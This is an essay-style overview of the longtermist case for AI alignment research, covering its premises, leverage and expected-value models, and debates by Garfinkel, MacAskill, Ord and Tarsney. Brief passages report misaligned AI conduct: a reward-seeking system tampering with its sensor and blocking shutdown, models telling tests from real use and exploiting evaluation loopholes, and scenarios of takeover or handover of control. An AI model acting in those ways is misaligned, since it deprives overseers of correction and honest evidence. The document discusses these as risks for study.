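# Is alignment research a high-leverage way to shape the far future?

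## The argument and its terms

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. Since the early 2010s some philosophers, computer scientists and donors have held that this work is among the best ways to improve the very long run. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with the time and money they have. Their case rests on how long the future may last and on the part AI may play in deciding how it goes. It has three premises and a conclusion:

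1. What most affects the value of an action is its effect on the far future, the period from roughly a century ahead to as long as Earth-originating life or its successors last.
2. The far future is sensitive to how machine intelligence develops: its value varies greatly with that development.
3. Safety research can influence how machine intelligence develops.
4. So there is a presumption in favour of safety research, which evidence on its efficiency can strengthen or defeat.

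An early numbered version of the argument appears in a footnote to *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Luke Muehlhauser, who then headed it. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had suggested this version to him without necessarily endorsing it. Beckstead's bolder wording starts from the claim that, to a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters. He also included the premise that research on "Friendly AI", MIRI's term for AI with humane and stable goals, is the most promising way to make machine intelligence turn out better. This comparative premise let him conclude that there is a "very strong presumption" in favor of the research. Muehlhauser thought it the most dubious and least explored premise of the set. Without it, the argument supports an ordinary presumption, which holds until specific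 evidence defeats it.

### The reasoning behind the premises

Todd (2013) pointed out in *How important are future generations?* that, barring a disaster, the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, so many millions of generations could follow this one. The resulting idea, that most of the people anyone can help are not yet born, is popular among effective altruists, according to GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014). Beckstead developed the idea in his doctoral dissertation, arguing that humanity could survive for billions or trillions of years and produce an enormous amount of good. How much it produces depends on the path it takes, which some actions today can alter. Those actions can therefore be worth vastly more, in expectation, than actions whose benefits arrive soon and then stop. The view that improving the far future is a key moral priority is now called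 longtermism.

Muehlhauser acknowledged that the argument assumes, among other things, risk neutrality, which means valuing a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand lives as highly as saving one life for certain. The argument alone also does not favour work on AI. He imagined that curing iodine deficiency in India might produce thousands of extra first-rate thinkers two generations later, who would help humanity through a dangerous century. He thought this unlikely, but someone who accepts the premise about the far future could still choose to fund iodine programmes.

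AI enters the argument through the claim about sensitivity. Muehlhauser thought that machine superintelligence would probably come, and that the values built into it would override other trends. If so, nearly all of anyone's influence on the far future comes from affecting how superintelligence develops. He compared this to launching a probe to settle distant solar systems just before they recede out of reach for good. Events on Earth can affect those systems only by changing what is in the probe.

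Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion from a definition of intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then the most intelligent agents are the most likely to shape the future, much as humans get their way whenever their interests conflict with those of other animals. Highly intelligent AI systems might also be better than people at preserving their goals, which could lead to lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world is very likely to last for a very long time. The paper adds that the argument should persuade altruists who care mainly about preventing suffering, since some AI outcomes could contain a great deal of it.

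Muehlhauser also listed objections that could defeat the argument. One might reject its moral assumptions, or deny that almost all influence on the far future comes through machine intelligence. The research might also be a poor way to affect the development of machine intelligence at present, compared with, say, studying AI strategy, improving technological forecasting or spreading effective altruism.

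### Machine intelligence, alignment and safety

Machine intelligence, or advanced AI, means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, or more. Writers set the threshold differently. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) uses a threshold from a survey: machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A "superintelligence" is a system far smarter than human experts in virtually every respect. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, preferred to define the technology by its effects. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

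An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend, including when nobody checks. Karnofsky gives a simple example of failure using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. DeepMind's Atari player learned to play many games very well this way, with the game score as its reward. A much more capable system might act in the world at large and receive its reward through a sensor. It could discover that the surest way to a high reward is to alter the sensor so that it always reports the maximum, and then to prevent anyone from switching the system off or repairing the sensor. This formally solves the problem the developers set, but it is almost certainly not what they wanted. GiveWell stresses that the danger is a system that pursues with great competence the precise but flawed goal it has, and such a system may understand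 people well.

The words "including when nobody checks" matter because developers learn about a system mostly by testing it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

Alignment research covers training methods meant to produce aligned systems, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and tests of alignment. Safety research is broader and includes any technical work that makes AI less likely to cause harm. Two questions from the research topics that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit funder, set out in 2015 show the difference. One is how to ensure that a system which meets its formal specification does not behave in unwanted ways, which belongs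 to alignment. The other is how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating a system, which is a security problem that would remain even if every system were perfectly aligned. Laws, treaties and company policies also affect how AI develops, but neither term covers them.

### Expected value, marginal effect and counterfactual impact

Defenders of the argument compare actions by expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. In the simplest case the arrival of machine intelligence goes well with probability *p*, leading to a future worth *G*, or badly, leading to a future worth *B*. Then

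expected value = *pG* + (1 − *p*)*B*.

If a piece of research raises *p* by a small amount Δ*p*, expected value rises by Δ*p* × (*G* − *B*). Each premise concerns part of this product. If effects on the far future matter most, differences in its value are much larger than any near-term benefit. If the far future is sensitive to machine intelligence, *G* and *B* are far apart. If safety research can improve the outcome, Δ*p* is above zero. Δ*p* can be zero even if the gap between *G* and *B* is huge, so the size of AI's impact does not determine how much good a researcher can do.

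The relevant Δ*p* is a marginal effect, the change that one more researcher or one more million dollars makes given the work already under way. It may be much smaller than the field's average effect, or larger. It must also be counterfactual, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. In an invented example, *G* is worth 1,000 units, *B* is worth nothing, and a laboratory finds a training method that raises *p* from 0.800 to 0.801, so the method is worth one unit. But if another laboratory would have found the method a year later, and that would still have been soon enough, the first laboratory's counterfactual impact is close to zero.

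### How the case took shape

MIRI was founded in 2000 on the premise that creating Friendly AI might be an especially efficient way to do good. The wider discussion took shape in 2013 and 2014, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano wrote several of its central essays. In *Influencing the Far Future* (2013), written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he asked which changes made now could last for millions of years. He listed extinction, a change in a civilisation's values, a general speeding-up of events (which he thought had little effect on the value of the future) and effects nobody had yet foreseen. He included "managing AI impacts" among the popular strategies for improving the far future, along with building a movement, analysing long-run effects and improving society's decision-making.

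Christiano wrote that technical safety work done in 2013 was very unlikely to bear directly on the eventual transition, though it might give later work a head start. He also reported that most AI researchers were moderately or highly sceptical, mainly because they thought human-level AI was distant and that people would know far more by the time they could influence it.

The following May, Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, gave a reason to think AI might make the future easier to influence than it was in the past. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, but he thought the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI arrives might have much longer-lasting consequences.

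Christiano gave his fullest statement in August 2014, in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*. He put the chance of human-level AI within his lifetime at more than one in five and named the effects he considered largest.

Economic growth would accelerate, probably by at least a factor of ten. Machines that do research would speed up research, including research on better machines, and with robots building robots, slow human population growth would no longer limit the economy. As historical evidence, he pointed to the fall in the economy's doubling time, from more than 1,500 years around ten thousand years ago to about 150 years in the seventeenth century and about 15 in the twentieth.

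Human wages would fall, probably very far, once machines could do everything as well as people. Horses had complemented carriages until machines replaced the horses. He hoped that people would stay rich in absolute terms, mainly by owning the machines.

The remaining impact was that human values would no longer be the only goals shaping the future. Human desires push the world steadily in one direction, unlike asteroids or shifting tectonic plates, and hardly any other goal-directed force has competed with them so far. This made Christiano optimistic that if people survive, the world should end up roughly as they want it. Automated decision-making could change that. He gave the example of PepsiCo, which might pursue profit if machines ran it, although profit is useful to society only as a means and nobody values it for its own sake. Today the firm consists of people and answers to people.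 Once machines do nearly all productive work, a few billion humans would have to oversee the equivalent of trillions of knowledge workers, and unsupervised systems would outnumber and outperform closely managed ones.

None of this requires a sudden seizure of power, and Christiano expected all the changes to come gradually. He thought faster growth and lower wages were relatively likely and, on balance, good for people. He considered the loss of exclusive human influence more speculative, probably bad, easier to prevent by coordination, and more important for the long run.

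Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, reached a larger public and described a faster, more violent scenario. In GiveWell's summary, Bostrom argued that AI might quickly go from human level to far beyond it, and could become an extremely powerful agent whose objectives conflict with human interests. In his best-known example, an AI with the goal of maximising a factory's paperclip output converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Someone who doubts this scenario can still accept Christiano's, and either would support the premise about sensitivity.

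In 2015 MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year, and Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research grants. The next year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made AI risk a major priority of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and judged the cause very important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. He had long doubted its tractability most, because he expected AI methods to change so much before transformative AI arrived that early technical work would probably be irrelevant. The chance that it would arrive early weakened that objection, and conversations about open technical problems persuaded him that there was useful work to do in any case.

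Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that the Open Philanthropy Project had by then given about $7.5 million to the cause of reducing AI risk. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million in 2025.

### AI in late 2026

The sceptics of 2013 thought human-level AI was too distant to work on, a view that is harder to defend now. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Leading systems still failed at some simple tasks, and the report left open whether progress up to 2030 would slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. Developers have since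 replaced their models several times. The Indian daily Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 releases by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the year to 18 November, twelve of them in the last six weeks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's own figure of 89.3% for its newest flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that business use is growing too, with weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user up 3.5 times between April and November.

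Christiano's worry about whose goals will shape the future has become a matter of company policy. On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman used the company's *People must remain in control of the future* to call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that both men reject a gradual handover of control to AI, and that Altman thinks preventing one requires accounting for competitive pressure and for both accidental and deliberate transfers. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi also opposes a handover, but expects very strong forces to push towards one even if the superintelligence is aligned.

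## Why a large impact is not the same as leverage

AI could change the world as much as industrialisation did without anyone being able to steer the result. Ben Garfinkel (2018) raised this objection with an audience of effective altruists in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*. He accepted that effects on future generations matter most, that technology will make the world very different, and that AI will probably be among the most transformative technologies. But he doubted that these claims were enough to show that people ought to work on AI. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, yet it is hard to name anything an individual could have done early in their development to produce a lasting and foreseeably good effect.

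### The Englishman of 1780

Garfinkel imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wants "this industry thing" to go well, judged by its effects on the world today. It is not clear that he could have done much. Baumann (2019), in *How can we influence the long-term future?*, placed a similar altruist in 1700 and thought that even if he knew in advance what was going to happen, he would struggle to find a specific action that changed the result.

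In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel considered what someone could have done to shape the far future around the time of the Industrial Revolution. They might have tried to influence which country industrialised first, since England's head start made it extremely dominant for a time, but England's position had faded a good deal two centuries later. They might also have helped inventions to spread or tried to speed up economic growth, which some people think has good long-run effects. Garfinkel doubted that any individual, or even a large organisation, could have made much difference, because the institutions of the time would have been hard to change and the outcome may have been close to inevitable. Someone who took up farming in 10,000 BC would have had even less idea what to do.

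Garfinkel said that leverage is what matters from a longtermist point of view. An outcome must be able to go one way or the other, and the result must be likely to last far into the future in a foreseeably good or bad way. Long-run importance may be necessary for leverage, but it is not sufficient.

The historical cases are suggestive but not decisive, because hardly anyone in 1780 was trying to improve the twenty-first century. The absence of successes therefore partly reflects a lack of attempts. The interview with Garfinkel also includes a modest counterexample. In the 1970s, scientists met to discuss the ethics of genetic engineering, well before the technology had large effects, and some of the norms they agreed on have survived. Lempel, the interviewer, added that some of the codes are now out of date and don't cover some experiments that many people consider dangerous.

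Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of long-run impact, and thought this work was well ahead of most alternatives because it had at least plausible routes to such impact. But he objected to treating the size of AI's effects as enough to show that the work is high-leverage.

### Leverage as a product

Garfinkel's condition fits into the expected-value formula from the previous section. Let *w* be the amount of work, in researcher-years for example, and let *q* be the chance that the difference between the two outcomes lasts. Then

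leverage = (Δ*p*/Δ*w*) × (*G* − *B*) × *q*.

Δ*p* is still the marginal effect of the work and *G* − *B* is still the stakes, while *q* discounts the stakes for the chance that later events erase the difference. The simpler product, Δ*p* × (*G* − *B*), is the case where *q* = 1. Using a single number for *q* is still a simplification, since effects can also fade gradually.

Foreseeability affects the first factor. Suppose a researcher's work would shift *p* by 0.001, but as far as anyone can tell, it is equally likely to raise or lower it. The expected change is then zero, however much the work turns out to matter. The Englishman of 1780 may have been in this position even if something he did changed the course of history.

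If either *q* or Δ*p* is zero, leverage is zero no matter how large the stakes are. A small enough value of either can also outweigh large stakes. In one hypothetical project, the stakes are a million units, a researcher-year raises the chance of the better outcome by one in ten million, and the difference has a one-in-ten chance of lasting. Its leverage is 0.01 units. In another, the stakes are only a thousand units, but a researcher-year raises the chance by one in a thousand and the difference has a one-in-two chance of lasting. Its leverage is 0.5 units, which is fifty times as much even though the stakes are a thousand times smaller.

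A defender of AI work can reply that real factors are rarely exactly zero, and that the far future is so large that a tiny chance of improving it is enough. The arithmetic is correct, but this holds only if the chance of doing good exceeds the chance of doing harm. When both are very small, it is hard to know which is larger, so the reply works only for someone who has a reason to expect a particular action to help.

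### Two neighbouring schemes

The philosopher William MacAskill uses a similar breakdown to judge historical events and present choices. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, set it out formally. They consider some feature of the world, such as the survival of civilisation, and an event that affects how long the feature lasts. Let *T* be the feature's duration given the event, and let Δ*T* and Δ*V* be the changes that the event makes to its duration and to the value it contributes. Then

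- significance = Δ*V*/Δ*T*, the average value per unit of time during the time the event adds;
- persistence = *T*;
- contingency = Δ*T*/*T*, the share of the duration that is due to the event.

Δ*V* is the product of persistence, contingency and significance. In their example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the event, it would be present only in the second and third periods. With the event, it is present in all four. Persistence is 4, and contingency is 1/2 because the event adds two of the four periods. Those two periods contribute 1 + 8 = 9 units, so significance is 9/2. The product is 4 × 1/2 × 9/2 = 9, which matches the value the event adds.

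Significance and persistence together correspond roughly to *G* − *B* and *q*, while contingency corresponds to the counterfactual part of Δ*p*. The basic version leaves out the amount of work needed, which MacAskill and colleagues include by treating the event as a small increase in something like a project's funding. They also use the word "leverage", but more narrowly, to mean the progress from the next unit of work divided by the average progress per unit over the whole problem.

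Effective altruists more often compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability, a scheme Holden Karnofsky proposed. Scale is the value of making progress on a problem, so it corresponds to (*G* − *B*) × *q*. Tractability and neglectedness together correspond to Δ*p*/Δ*w*. In the version MacAskill and colleagues describe, neglectedness is 1 divided by the work already going into the problem. If progress grows with the logarithm of total work, one more person on a problem with 100 workers achieves a hundred times as much as one more on an equally tractable problem with 10,000. Garfinkel appealed to neglectedness in 2018 when he said that probably fewer than a hundred people worked on technical safety or governance with an eye to the very long run. Funding has since grown many times over, which weakens his point. Neglect is also a reason for more work only where returns diminish, and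 a problem may be neglected because nobody can do anything about it.

### Three cases

Industrialisation had enormous effects, but if some country was going to industrialise soon anyway, an inventor who brought the steam engine forward by ten years mainly changed when industrialisation happened. In that case, the contingency of industrialisation on the inventor's work is close to zero. The inventor had leverage only if the ten years themselves made a permanent difference.

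Which country led the industrial revolution is a better candidate for leverage, since it could perhaps have been a different country and it mattered a great deal to people at the time. But persistence is weak here, because England's lead faded. Garfinkel argued similarly, while admitting it sounded callous, that a mid-sized war by historical standards may leave too little trace after several generations to matter much from a longtermist point of view.

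A founding constitution plausibly passes the test for leverage. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in Philadelphia could have made different choices, and, as Garfinkel noted in the 2020 interview, their decisions have lasted for hundreds of years and shaped the political systems of other countries that copied them. Some of the people involved knew what was at stake. John Adams, later the second president, thought that America's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years" and that a bad start would be very hard to correct. However, the evidence so far covers only a little over two centuries, which is short compared with the far future. It is also easier to predict that a constitution will last than which of its provisions will be good under conditions nobody has seen yet.

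Early work on AI could have leverage if the development of AI resembles the drafting of a constitution more than the arrival of steam power. Whether it does depends on whether it involves choices that could go either way and whose results would last. We can't tell this from the size of the technology's effects.

### Is the present a hinge of history?

Anyone who thinks work on AI now has enormous leverage also thinks that people alive today have far more influence on the future than most people who will ever live. The philosopher Derek Parfit believed something similar and called our time "the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) considers such unusual influence quite unlikely.

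MacAskill measures the influence of a time by how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it for later. This depends partly on what the person knows. A hunter-gatherer who had a chance to shape the whole human future, but no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time without being influential in this sense. MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

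MacAskill's main argument starts from prior probabilities, which are how likely one should think a claim is before looking at specific evidence. He adopts the self-sampling assumption, under which a person should reason as if they were a random member of everyone who ever lives. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles a small part of the galaxy, it could be one in a million trillion. Raising the chance from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance supplies a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The case for AI as the decisive event in history consists of informal arguments about the future, and MacAskill does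 not see how they could provide such strong evidence.

He also finds the conclusion "fishy". Someone whose reasoning places them at the decisive moment of history should suspect the reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. People's tendency to exaggerate the importance of events around them is a further reason for suspicion.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, had already challenged the prior in comments on an earlier version, which MacAskill (2019) posted as *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Ord argued that the prior should favour early times, because extinction or permanent lock-in can happen only once and rules out later influential times. If such an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening in each period, and has not happened in *n* periods, then by Laplace's rule of succession the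 chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives roughly 1 in 2,000 for this century. Ord preferred to count human lives instead of years. About a twentieth of the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the figure to about 5%, or 2.5% on a variant of the rule. Ordinary evidence could easily lift that above 10%.

MacAskill replied that this kind of prior gives strange results in other cases. The first person ever to live would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. The result also depends on the starting point, which could be the origin of our species, of mammals or of the computer. Ord agreed that he would not use the rule for strength, where early cases do not prevent later ones. He thought MacAskill's prior had a worse problem, because it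 implies that extinction or lock-in in the next century is almost impossible, whatever the evidence.

Much of this disagreement arises because Ord assigns a prior to the claim that a one-off event will happen soon, while MacAskill assigns one to the claim that particular people have the most influence. A permanent lock-in could happen this century without anyone being able to affect it. In the leverage formula, Ord's prior makes high stakes and a lasting result more plausible, but it does not determine Δ*p*.

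Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill builds a vast future population into the claim itself, although Parfit's point was that survival is uncertain. If *N* is the unknown number of people still to live, in millions, the prior chance of being among the most influential million is the expected value of 1/*N*, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of *N*. A 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last makes the prior at least about 1 in 77,000. That is still low, but much of the remaining improbability comes from picking out one million people among the living, not from which era is special. MacAskill can answer with a 2020 note on his post, where he explained that he was testing the joint claim that we are at the most influential time and have an enormous future ahead. Someone who believes that wise action now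 would probably secure such a future has to give that joint claim a substantial probability too.

MacAskill grants that the present is unusual in ways that matter for influence. Humanity is small and lives on one planet, so a given amount of resources is a large share of the total. Economic growth is also extraordinarily fast and cannot continue for long. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If critical technologies tend to appear in periods of rapid progress, this is a likely time for one. He accepts that such facts should raise the probability a good deal, and in 2019 he put it between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called made-up and unstable. But these facts apply almost as well to the next few centuries as to our own lifetimes.

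MacAskill also argues that influence is still rising. A well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how long humanity might last, would have done better to pass resources on to us. We should likewise expect later people to know more than we do. Mogensen replies that this argument depends on an unclear line between direct spending and investment. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, yet seems to count shaping a society's values through religious institutions as direct spending, though both work by changing what later people do. If the value of investing has risen as fast as the value of spending, the trend is no reason to wait.

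The case for alignment research can survive without the hinge hypothesis. In his 2019 post, MacAskill allowed that even a 0.1% chance of living at the hinge might justify substantial work on extinction and lock-in, given the stakes. A time can offer high leverage even if some later time offers more, although that would be a reason to save resources. The argument from priors does more to weaken confidence, because it gives a reason to distrust any reasoning that puts us at the centre of history. MacAskill has since moved towards the view he criticised. An 80,000 Hours interview with him has a chapter headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history", and by 2025 he believed that humanity was entering one of the most critical periods it has ever faced.

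## Whether effects on the far future can last and be foreseen

The first premise, that effects on the far future matter most, can guide a choice only if some actions available now have very long-lasting effects and people can tell roughly whether those effects will be good. Most everyday actions probably meet neither condition, so defenders of the premise usually limit it to a few kinds of decision.

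Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, limit their claim to decisions such as how a society or a donor spends money on doing good, and which career a person chooses. They claim that in these cases any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and that most of its benefit arrives there. They use bednets that protect people from malaria as a near-term standard. These save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They ask whether any attempt to improve the far future does much better than that.

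### How many people could live

If humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years, which is within the normal range for a mammal species, roughly 10<sup>14</sup> (a hundred trillion) people are still to come. The number rises to about 10<sup>27</sup> if humanity settles the solar system, and to about 10<sup>36</sup> if it settles the galaxy. It could be higher still if conscious computer programs are possible.

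Greaves and MacAskill weight each of these futures by its probability, so the futures with the most lives dominate the average. A 0.01% chance that humans fill the galaxy contributes 10<sup>32</sup> lives to that average. They think any reasonable estimate of the average is at least 10<sup>24</sup>. Because that figure depends on speculative scenarios, they also try 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>. The lowest estimate leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

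### States that persist

A vast future does not make present actions important if their effects fade within a few generations. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of some decisions do fade, but they make an exception for persistent states, which the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. If the world may soon settle into one of two such states, one much better than the other, an action that changes the odds has an effect that lasts as long as the states do.

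Extinction is the clearest example of a lasting effect, since humans would almost certainly not evolve a second time. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that an asteroid more than 10 km across hits the Earth in the next century at 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that early detection would cut that chance by 5%. Finding the remaining asteroids of this size would cost at most $1.2 billion, so each $100 lowers the risk of extinction by about 3 × 10<sup>−19</sup>. In expectation, that saves 300,000 lives if 10<sup>24</sup> people are still to come, 0.3 if 10<sup>18</sup> are, and 0.00003 if 10<sup>14</sup> are. Asteroid detection therefore saves more lives per dollar than bednets on the two larger estimates, but far fewer on the smallest.

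Their figures for pandemic preparedness are 200 million, 200 and 0.02 lives per $100, so on the smallest estimate it also falls just short of bednets. Of the options they cost, only work on advanced AI still beats bednets on that estimate, and that result depends on their guess about what the spending would achieve. Someone who expects humanity to stay on Earth for a million years therefore has much less reason to accept the premise than the headline numbers imply.

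Institutions can also persist. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society could set up a fund to spend on the far future when good opportunities arise. They cite Texas's Permanent School Fund, founded in 1854, and King's School in Canterbury, which dates from 597. If such funds had a 2% chance of failing each year, the Texas fund would have had only a one-in-thirty chance of surviving until now. Survivors are easier to notice than failures, although Greaves and MacAskill do not know of many government funds that were meant to last but collapsed. A school can also survive for fourteen centuries while its purposes change completely, and even that is short compared with a million years. Greaves and MacAskill think AI could make a political order far more durable, because an AI system in control of society would not age and could copy itself.

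### Which moral views support the premise

Greaves and MacAskill start by assuming total utilitarianism, on which an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, whenever they live. They also assume that the best action is the one with the highest expected value. They then relax these assumptions to see which ones affect their conclusion.

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction is terrible for the people who die, but people who never exist lose nothing, so the asteroid calculation loses most of its value. Greaves and MacAskill think these views weaken their argument about AI less, because in their scenarios a huge population exists either way and the development of AI affects how well those people live.

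Different people would exist in each scenario, and some strict person-affecting views hold that outcomes with different people in them cannot be compared. On these views, the argument about AI fails too. Greaves and MacAskill reject such views as implausible. They also point out that climate policy changes who will be born, so anyone who thinks such effects create no obligations will struggle to explain why governments should prevent warming that mostly harms later generations.

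Discounting weakens the case more. Economists sometimes apply a rate of pure time preference, which gives wellbeing less weight because it comes later. At 1% a year, a life in a thousand years counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and the entire future of a population that stayed the same size forever would count for only about as much as 100 years of wellbeing at today's level. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate defeats their argument. They report that almost all moral philosophers favour a rate of zero, but in one survey of economists who specialise in discounting, only 38% agreed.

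People who give priority to preventing suffering can accept that the far future matters most and still regard preventing extinction as harmful, because they may fear that a larger civilisation would contain more suffering. Greaves and MacAskill reply that work on AI could improve a civilisation that will exist anyway, which is good even if that civilisation is worse than none. They are right if the AI outcome to avoid is a populous one. If it is an empty universe, preventing it raises the same problem as preventing extinction. With that qualification, a wider range of moral views supports shaping AI than supports preventing extinction.

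### How soon the difference disappears

The leverage formula used a single number, *q*, for the chance that a difference lasts. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney instead models how that chance falls over time. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is a public health programme that would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, an amount he uses as his unit of value. The other is reducing the risk of human extinction, for which he counts only the benefits after the first thousand years.

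The model has three parts:

- *p* is the amount by which the money raises the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years. Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for that long, it could raise the chance by at least one percentage point. He then gives the grant a proportional share. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10<sup>16</sup> hours of work available, so *p* = 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He thinks the true figure is almost certainly much higher.
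- *r* is the yearly rate of events that would nullify the difference. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the grant saved. Alternatively, if humans had died out, another intelligent species could have evolved or arrived from elsewhere and taken their place. Once either kind of event has happened, it no longer matters whether anyone made the grant. The chance that neither has happened after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>.
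- *v* is the value of civilisation per year. If humanity stays on Earth, Tarsney holds this at 6 billion years of healthy life, or 600,000 units. If it spreads to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the volume it reaches grows with the cube of time, and he assumes that the average star supports 300 million people.

The rate *r* works like a discount rate, but it applies because effects get undone, so even someone who cares equally about all generations has to use it.

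For a civilisation that stays on Earth, adding up the value over all future years gives approximately

expected value = *p* × *v* / *r*.

With Tarsney's figures, *p* × *v* is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> × 600,000 = 0.000000012. If a nullifying event happens once in a million years on average, *r* is 0.000001 and the grant is worth 0.012 units, or 120 years of healthy life, compared with 10,000 from the health programme. The grant matches the health programme only if *r* is as low as about 0.000000012, or one nullifying event every 83 million years. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, because the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone exceed that rate.

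Space settlement greatly changes the result. The table gives the grant's value in both versions of the model, as a multiple of the health programme's value.

| Nullifying events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |
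| Break-even rate | 0.000000012 | 0.000135 |

In the space version, cutting *r* by a factor of ten can make the grant ten thousand times as valuable, because the difference lasts ten times as long and the number of settled stars grows with the cube of that time. The break-even rate is about one event every 7,400 years.

It is hard to say whether the real rate is lower than that. The most pessimistic academic estimate Tarsney knows of is a 50% chance of extinction this century, or about 0.7% a year. If the risk stayed that high, the grant would do very little for the far future, because something else would soon destroy the civilisation it had saved. People who think extinction risk is high now and that reducing it has immense long-run value must therefore expect the risk to fall steeply later. Many do, and call the present a "time of perils". Tarsney finds this plausible but speculative,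 and cites the philosopher David Thorstad's work against it. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but might do little against engineered diseases or hostile AI.

The results are just as sensitive to the other inputs. If $1 million lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and the Earth's civilisation produced a hundred times as much value as today, the break-even rate without space settlement would be 0.006 a year, close to the most pessimistic estimate of the present risk.

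Tarsney handles this uncertainty by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is one in a million or lower. The grant is then worth at least 47 units. By expected value alone, trying to improve the far future is clearly the better choice, but nearly all of its advantage comes from scenarios that are very improbable on Tarsney's cautious figures. This raises a separate dispute about acting on tiny probabilities.

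Tarsney expects *r* to be higher for reforms of institutions or values than for preventing extinction, because later people can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. For alignment research, the relevant events are those that would replace the goals of the AI systems in charge or would have led to well-aligned systems anyway. He also worries that a civilisation might survive for millions of years while drifting between good and bad conditions. Saving it would then have a lasting effect, but the expected value of that effect would be small.

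### Cluelessness

Tarsney's *p* may be tiny, but it is positive, whereas some philosophers doubt that we can know even whether our effects on the far future will be good or bad. James Lenman raised this problem for everyday actions. A trip to the shops slightly delays other people, which can change when they conceive children and so who is born, and the consequences spread for centuries. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, answers that this kind of ignorance is harmless because the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. We have no more reason to expect a wonderful person to be born because of the trip than because of staying at home.

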